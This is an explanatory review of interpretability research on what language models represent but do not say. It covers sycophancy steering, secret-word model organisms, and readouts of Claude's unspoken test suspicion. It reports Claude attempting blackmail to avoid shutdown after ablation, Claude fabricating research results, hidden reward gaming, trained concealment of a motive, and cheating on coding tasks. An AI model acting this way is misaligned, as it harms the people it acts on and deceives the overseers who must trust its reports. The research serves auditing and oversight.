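For routine requests, Chen and colleagues tried steering instead. They averaged the difference between the last-position states with and without the context over 30 separate pairs of prompts, then added the resulting direction to Qwen3.5-9B at layer 11. The model then corrected 58.2% of the 134 claims it had accepted, including partial corrections. When given an instruction to check facts instead, it corrected 20.5%. In a smaller test with 20 claims, the model corrected 50% when steered with this direction and 10% when steered with a random one.

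Steering also lowered accuracy on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 77.6% to 61.0%. A second method, which amplified the claim's representation in the last layer, corrected only 32.8% but did not lower accuracy on these questions. The corrections from steering don't show that the model recovered an earlier answer. The steering direction points from prompts with instructions to prompts without them, so it may simply weaken the instruction not to comment.

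Early stopping also helps against wrong examples in models somewhat newer than GPT-J. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and versions of both trained to give better predictions at intermediate layers. Each model stopped at the first layer where the probability of its top label passed a threshold. When the examples were wrong, stopping early beat running the full model on most datasets across a broad range of thresholds, and some thresholds kept nearly all the benefit of right examples. Ignoring the wrong examples also beat the full model, so early stopping is useful mainly when nobody knows whether the examples are right.

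None of these results shows that reading the answer from an earlier layer makes current models more accurate in general. On ordinary inputs, the earlier answer is often unfinished. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) applied the logit lens to 5,000 decisions by the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. The top-ranked token matched the final one in at most 0.2% of cases up to layer 23, in 32% at layer 32 and in 78% at layer 35. Stopping one layer early would have changed more than a fifth of the outputs. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that most newer models allow almost no early stopping.

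Further training has reduced sycophancy more than any of these interventions. Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same base model with updated post-training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% to 3.5%, although the top heads for wrong opinions and for false statements still mostly overlapped. Removing the sycophancy direction from the newer model's hidden states raised agreement by 27 points, so the improvement still depends on information that this intervention erases.

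## A secret word and a suspected test: what models hold but do not say

When a model goes along with a user's false claim, researchers can rarely be sure that it represented the correct fact internally. They can be surer when they planted the hidden information themselves, so several studies train a model to use a secret without stating it, then check whether a readout finds the secret. Similar readouts suggest that Claude sometimes treats a task as a test without saying so, but researchers have no known answer to check those readouts against.

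### Twenty models with a secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game based on Taboo. Each copy had its own secret word, a common single-token noun such as "moon", "smile" or "dance". Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gave hints and the user asked for more or guessed wrongly. The secret word never appeared in these conversations or in the prompt, so each copy had to infer it from the hints.

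While the copies wrote hints, the logit lens often gave the secret word a high probability in the middle to late layers. In one example, "smile" peaked between about layers 30 and 37. The peaks often fell on predictable tokens such as "a" and "the". To turn the readouts into a guess, Cywiński and colleagues averaged each vocabulary token's probability at layer 32 over the n positions of the response:

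score(v) = (1/n) · Σ p(32, t, v)

Here p(32, t, v) is the probability of token v in the readout at position t. Averaging favours words that are probable at several positions. In a 40-token response, a word with a probability of 0.5 at four positions scores 0.05, while a word with a probability of 0.9 at only one position scores about 0.02. The method ignored tokens that the model had written, since the secret could not be among them.

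The table shows how often this found the word, compared with methods that use only text.

| Method | Models whose word it found at least once in ten attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
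| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |

The lens found the word far more often than direct questions did, so the hidden states must have contained it. But a second model that only read the hints did better with one guess than the lens did with five. A good hint narrows down the word, so the text already revealed much of the secret. A sparse autoencoder found about as many words as the lens with one guess, but fewer with five. Its score also depends on the experimenters matching features to the secret words by hand.

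### Secrets that are not in use

The follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two kinds of secret. Some copies of Gemma learned to answer as though the user were always a woman, or always a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, without revealing the instruction. A smaller model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without a readout.

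| What the auditor received | Word, from a hint | Word, direct question | Gender, ordinary question | Gender, direct question | Instruction, ordinary question | Instruction, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 51.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Text and logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| Text and nearest tokens | 85.1 | 2.8 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
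| Text and autoencoder descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Reply with a prewritten opening | – | 4.3 | – | 95.5 | – | 95.9 |

The word and gender figures are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would get the gender right 50% of the time. The instruction figures are ratings of how closely the best of five guesses matched the instruction. "Nearest tokens" are those whose starting vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the hidden state.

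No readout was best for all three secrets, and on ordinary questions the logit lens worsened guesses about the instruction. In a control, the auditor received a logit lens readout from the original Gemma, which had no secret, and its success with hints fell from 42.1% to 19.4%. This shows that a poor readout can do harm, and that the gain from the secret-keeping model's readout came from that model's training.

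Almost every method failed when the user asked directly for the word. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so the hidden states contain it in only a fraction of replies. A readout can find what the model is using at that moment, but not everything stored in its weights, so an audit that finds nothing doesn't rule out a secret.

Prewritten openings such as "My secret is:" worked on more than 95% of direct questions about gender and equally well for the instruction. For the secret word, the model often completed the sentence with a wrong word, such as "secret". Success rose sharply when the prompt also asked for the word in another language. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that training suppressed the English token "gold" but left the concept intact. This fits the logit lens readouts during hints, which included "gold" in several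 languages.

An earlier draft of the follow-up reported much better results for the readouts. Its word and gender models were trained only on conversations about their secrets, which left traces of the secret throughout their hidden states. For the later version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The 20 models in the first study were also trained only on the game, so their lens scores may be too high as well.

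### A reader that learns to overlook the secret

An activation oracle is a readout that is itself a language model, trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's hidden states. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested oracles on copies of Qwen3-8B that hid one of five words. An oracle trained on a secret-keeping model became worse at finding that model's secret.

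The effect was clearest for copies that gave hints and had trained only on the game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named their secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. Probes could still decode the word inside the failing oracles, so the information was present but did not reach their answers. One likely reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret, which was present throughout training and never helped it tell one right answer from another.

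Bersia and Gaintseva also found that probes could identify the secret word almost perfectly from the Qwen copies' hidden states, even on unrelated requests. But the probes' training and test examples came from the same copies, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing between the copies without detecting the word itself.

### A staged blackmail scenario

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to safety tests in which nobody had planted a secret. One test examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail. Claude played an assistant with access to a company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day.

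As Claude read about the affair, the readout contained "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". When Claude read about the shutdown, the readout contained "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Some of these words only describe the emails, but "leverage" suggests a use for them. The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional" when Claude was reading the early part of the prompt, although the emails were presented as real.

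To test whether these signs of suspicion affected Claude's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for 28 related tokens, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They did this at every position, from about layer 38 to layer 92. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Intact model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Claude wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
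| Runs in which Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in ablated runs would have been about 1 in 10,000. Claude still refused in most of the ablated runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that suspicion of a test was one cause of its good behaviour, though not the only one.

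Neel Nanda objects that the ablation may only have stopped Claude from writing certain words. Claude reasons in writing before it acts, and a sentence saying that the scenario is a test affects everything it writes afterwards. Banning those words from the output might therefore have had a similar effect, even if nothing else inside the model had changed. This is a serious concern because the ablation included the later layers, where removing a country's direction had made Claude less likely to name that country. Repeating the experiment with only the earlier layers would be a better test of unspoken suspicion.

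Nanda also partly answers this objection. Claude never attempted blackmail in the intact runs, including the roughly 52 in which it didn't mention a test. If leaving out the words had been enough to make blackmail as likely as it was after ablation, about four of those 52 runs should have included an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. This suggests that ablation did more than remove the words, but it isn't conclusive, because Claude may have left out the suspicion in the runs where it had the clearest ethical reasons to refuse.

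The experiment also compared the intact model only with the ablated one. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show how much of the change came from general damage to Claude's reasoning.

### Planted search results

In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 had a suspicion that it did not mention. An AI auditor told Claude to search for anything it was curious about, and Claude chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude ignored them and reported research progress that it had made up.

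At one position inside the planted results, the readout contained "fake", "fraud", "poison", "prompt" and "injection". A prompt injection is text that someone plants to manipulate a model that reads it. "Fake" could express doubt about the news, but "injection" suggests that Claude suspected this kind of manipulation. Nanda was impressed because he would not have reached this explanation from the transcript alone. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude left out the results because it had recognised the injection. The readout makes that plausible, but they did not ablate the words to see whether Claude would then report the results.

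Words like these can also reflect what a model was trained on. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that was trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the readout contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were almost absent in a comparison model. These words were already common after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Gurnee and colleagues interpret them as a representation of deceptive intent, but the hidden states may simply encode the documents' subject, as they encoded the secret words in the guessing game.

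### Turning a hidden state into sentences

Single words leave much to the reader's interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that produces sentences instead. It uses two further copies of the model. The verbaliser, V, receives a hidden state and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor, R, receives only the text and tries to recreate the hidden state. Training adjusts both to minimise

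loss = average of ‖ h − R( V(h) ) ‖²

The idea is that if R can rebuild the state from a text, the text must contain much of the state's information. This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

Editing the text provides a causal test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's texts mentioned both the reward and a possible alignment test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these texts, used R to turn both versions into hidden states, and added the difference to Claude's state at one token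 of the system prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

Because the edit changed only the reward, this is good evidence that the texts captured something Claude used in choosing its answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In another case, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's texts referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that Claude noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to hide it. A separate attribution analysis suggested that Claude reported 491 because it had worked out that answer before calling the tool, and its own result influenced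 the answer more than the tool's output did.

### How often Claude appears to suspect a test

Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in Claude on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never expressed suspicion there. It was below 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations with users who had allowed their data to be used.

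These figures are for Opus 4.6. To calculate them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the hidden state at each one. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

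The percentages depend heavily on this rule. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of being positive, that would be enough to produce the 26%. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the result to about 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated and is useful only for comparing one set of transcripts with another. On the blackmail test, the measure fell below the rate at which Claude openly mentioned a test, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

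Real programming work is a better comparison for SWE-bench than general conversation. Of 50 internal transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, two (4%) were counted as showing awareness, and both were about designing evaluations. The gap between 4% and the 26% for SWE-bench is large, but its meaning is less clear. One description that counted as awareness noted that the text matched the format of SWE-bench tasks. A model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark from its training data without concluding that someone was testing it.

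Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Making the prompts of 11 evaluations look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Adding a vector associated with being tested to Claude's hidden states raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The steering result shows that the verbaliser responds to that vector, but not that it describes unaltered states correctly.

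### When the verbaliser invents content

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false statements. For a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general subject were right more often than specific details, and that statements recurring at several tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. Removing a true statement from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to identify individual errors.

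Researchers can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt, but they have no such record of what Claude suspected. The verbaliser is also a full language model and can draw its own conclusions. Given a hidden state that represents a bug in familiar open-source code, it might infer that the text comes from a benchmark even if Claude had not. A powerful probe has the same weakness.

Anthropic tested the autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had been trained to exploit supposed biases in the models that score its answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to discover the motive without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in fewer than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so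 its own weights contained the same planted knowledge. Some of what it reported may have come from those weights, which would help an audit but make the result weaker evidence about the hidden states.

The Jacobian lens also showed signs of this motive. In a model altered to have the same hidden aim, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the altered model.

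### Comparing a readout with the text alone

A readout is useful to an auditor only if it provides information that the transcript does not. An independent tester tried a published Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a version of the model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting these cases in new data. A baseline that used only the words of the transcript, giving more weight to rarer ones, scored 0.690. The lens's lead of 0.056 was smaller than the minimum margin the tester had set in advance.

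The tester also ran the lens on inputs without hidden behaviour, to see whether it would find concealment that wasn't there. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which the tester called chance. But if guessing would score 0.5, as is usual for such measures, the result was slightly above chance, and part of the lens's apparent success may have come from something other than the hidden behaviour.

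Another simple baseline for test awareness would be to ask Claude afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder because a follow-up question lets Claude draw new conclusions from the whole transcript and depends on Claude answering honestly. Both reasons are plausible, but a direct comparison would show how much they matter.

For now, Nanda considers the Jacobian lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. He still regards access to the reasoning steps that models don't write down as an important backup to monitoring what they do write. Hard problems currently push models to write out their reasoning, because a single pass through the layers allows only a limited number of steps. Larger models can fit more steps into one pass, so the most concerning steps might never appear in the text.
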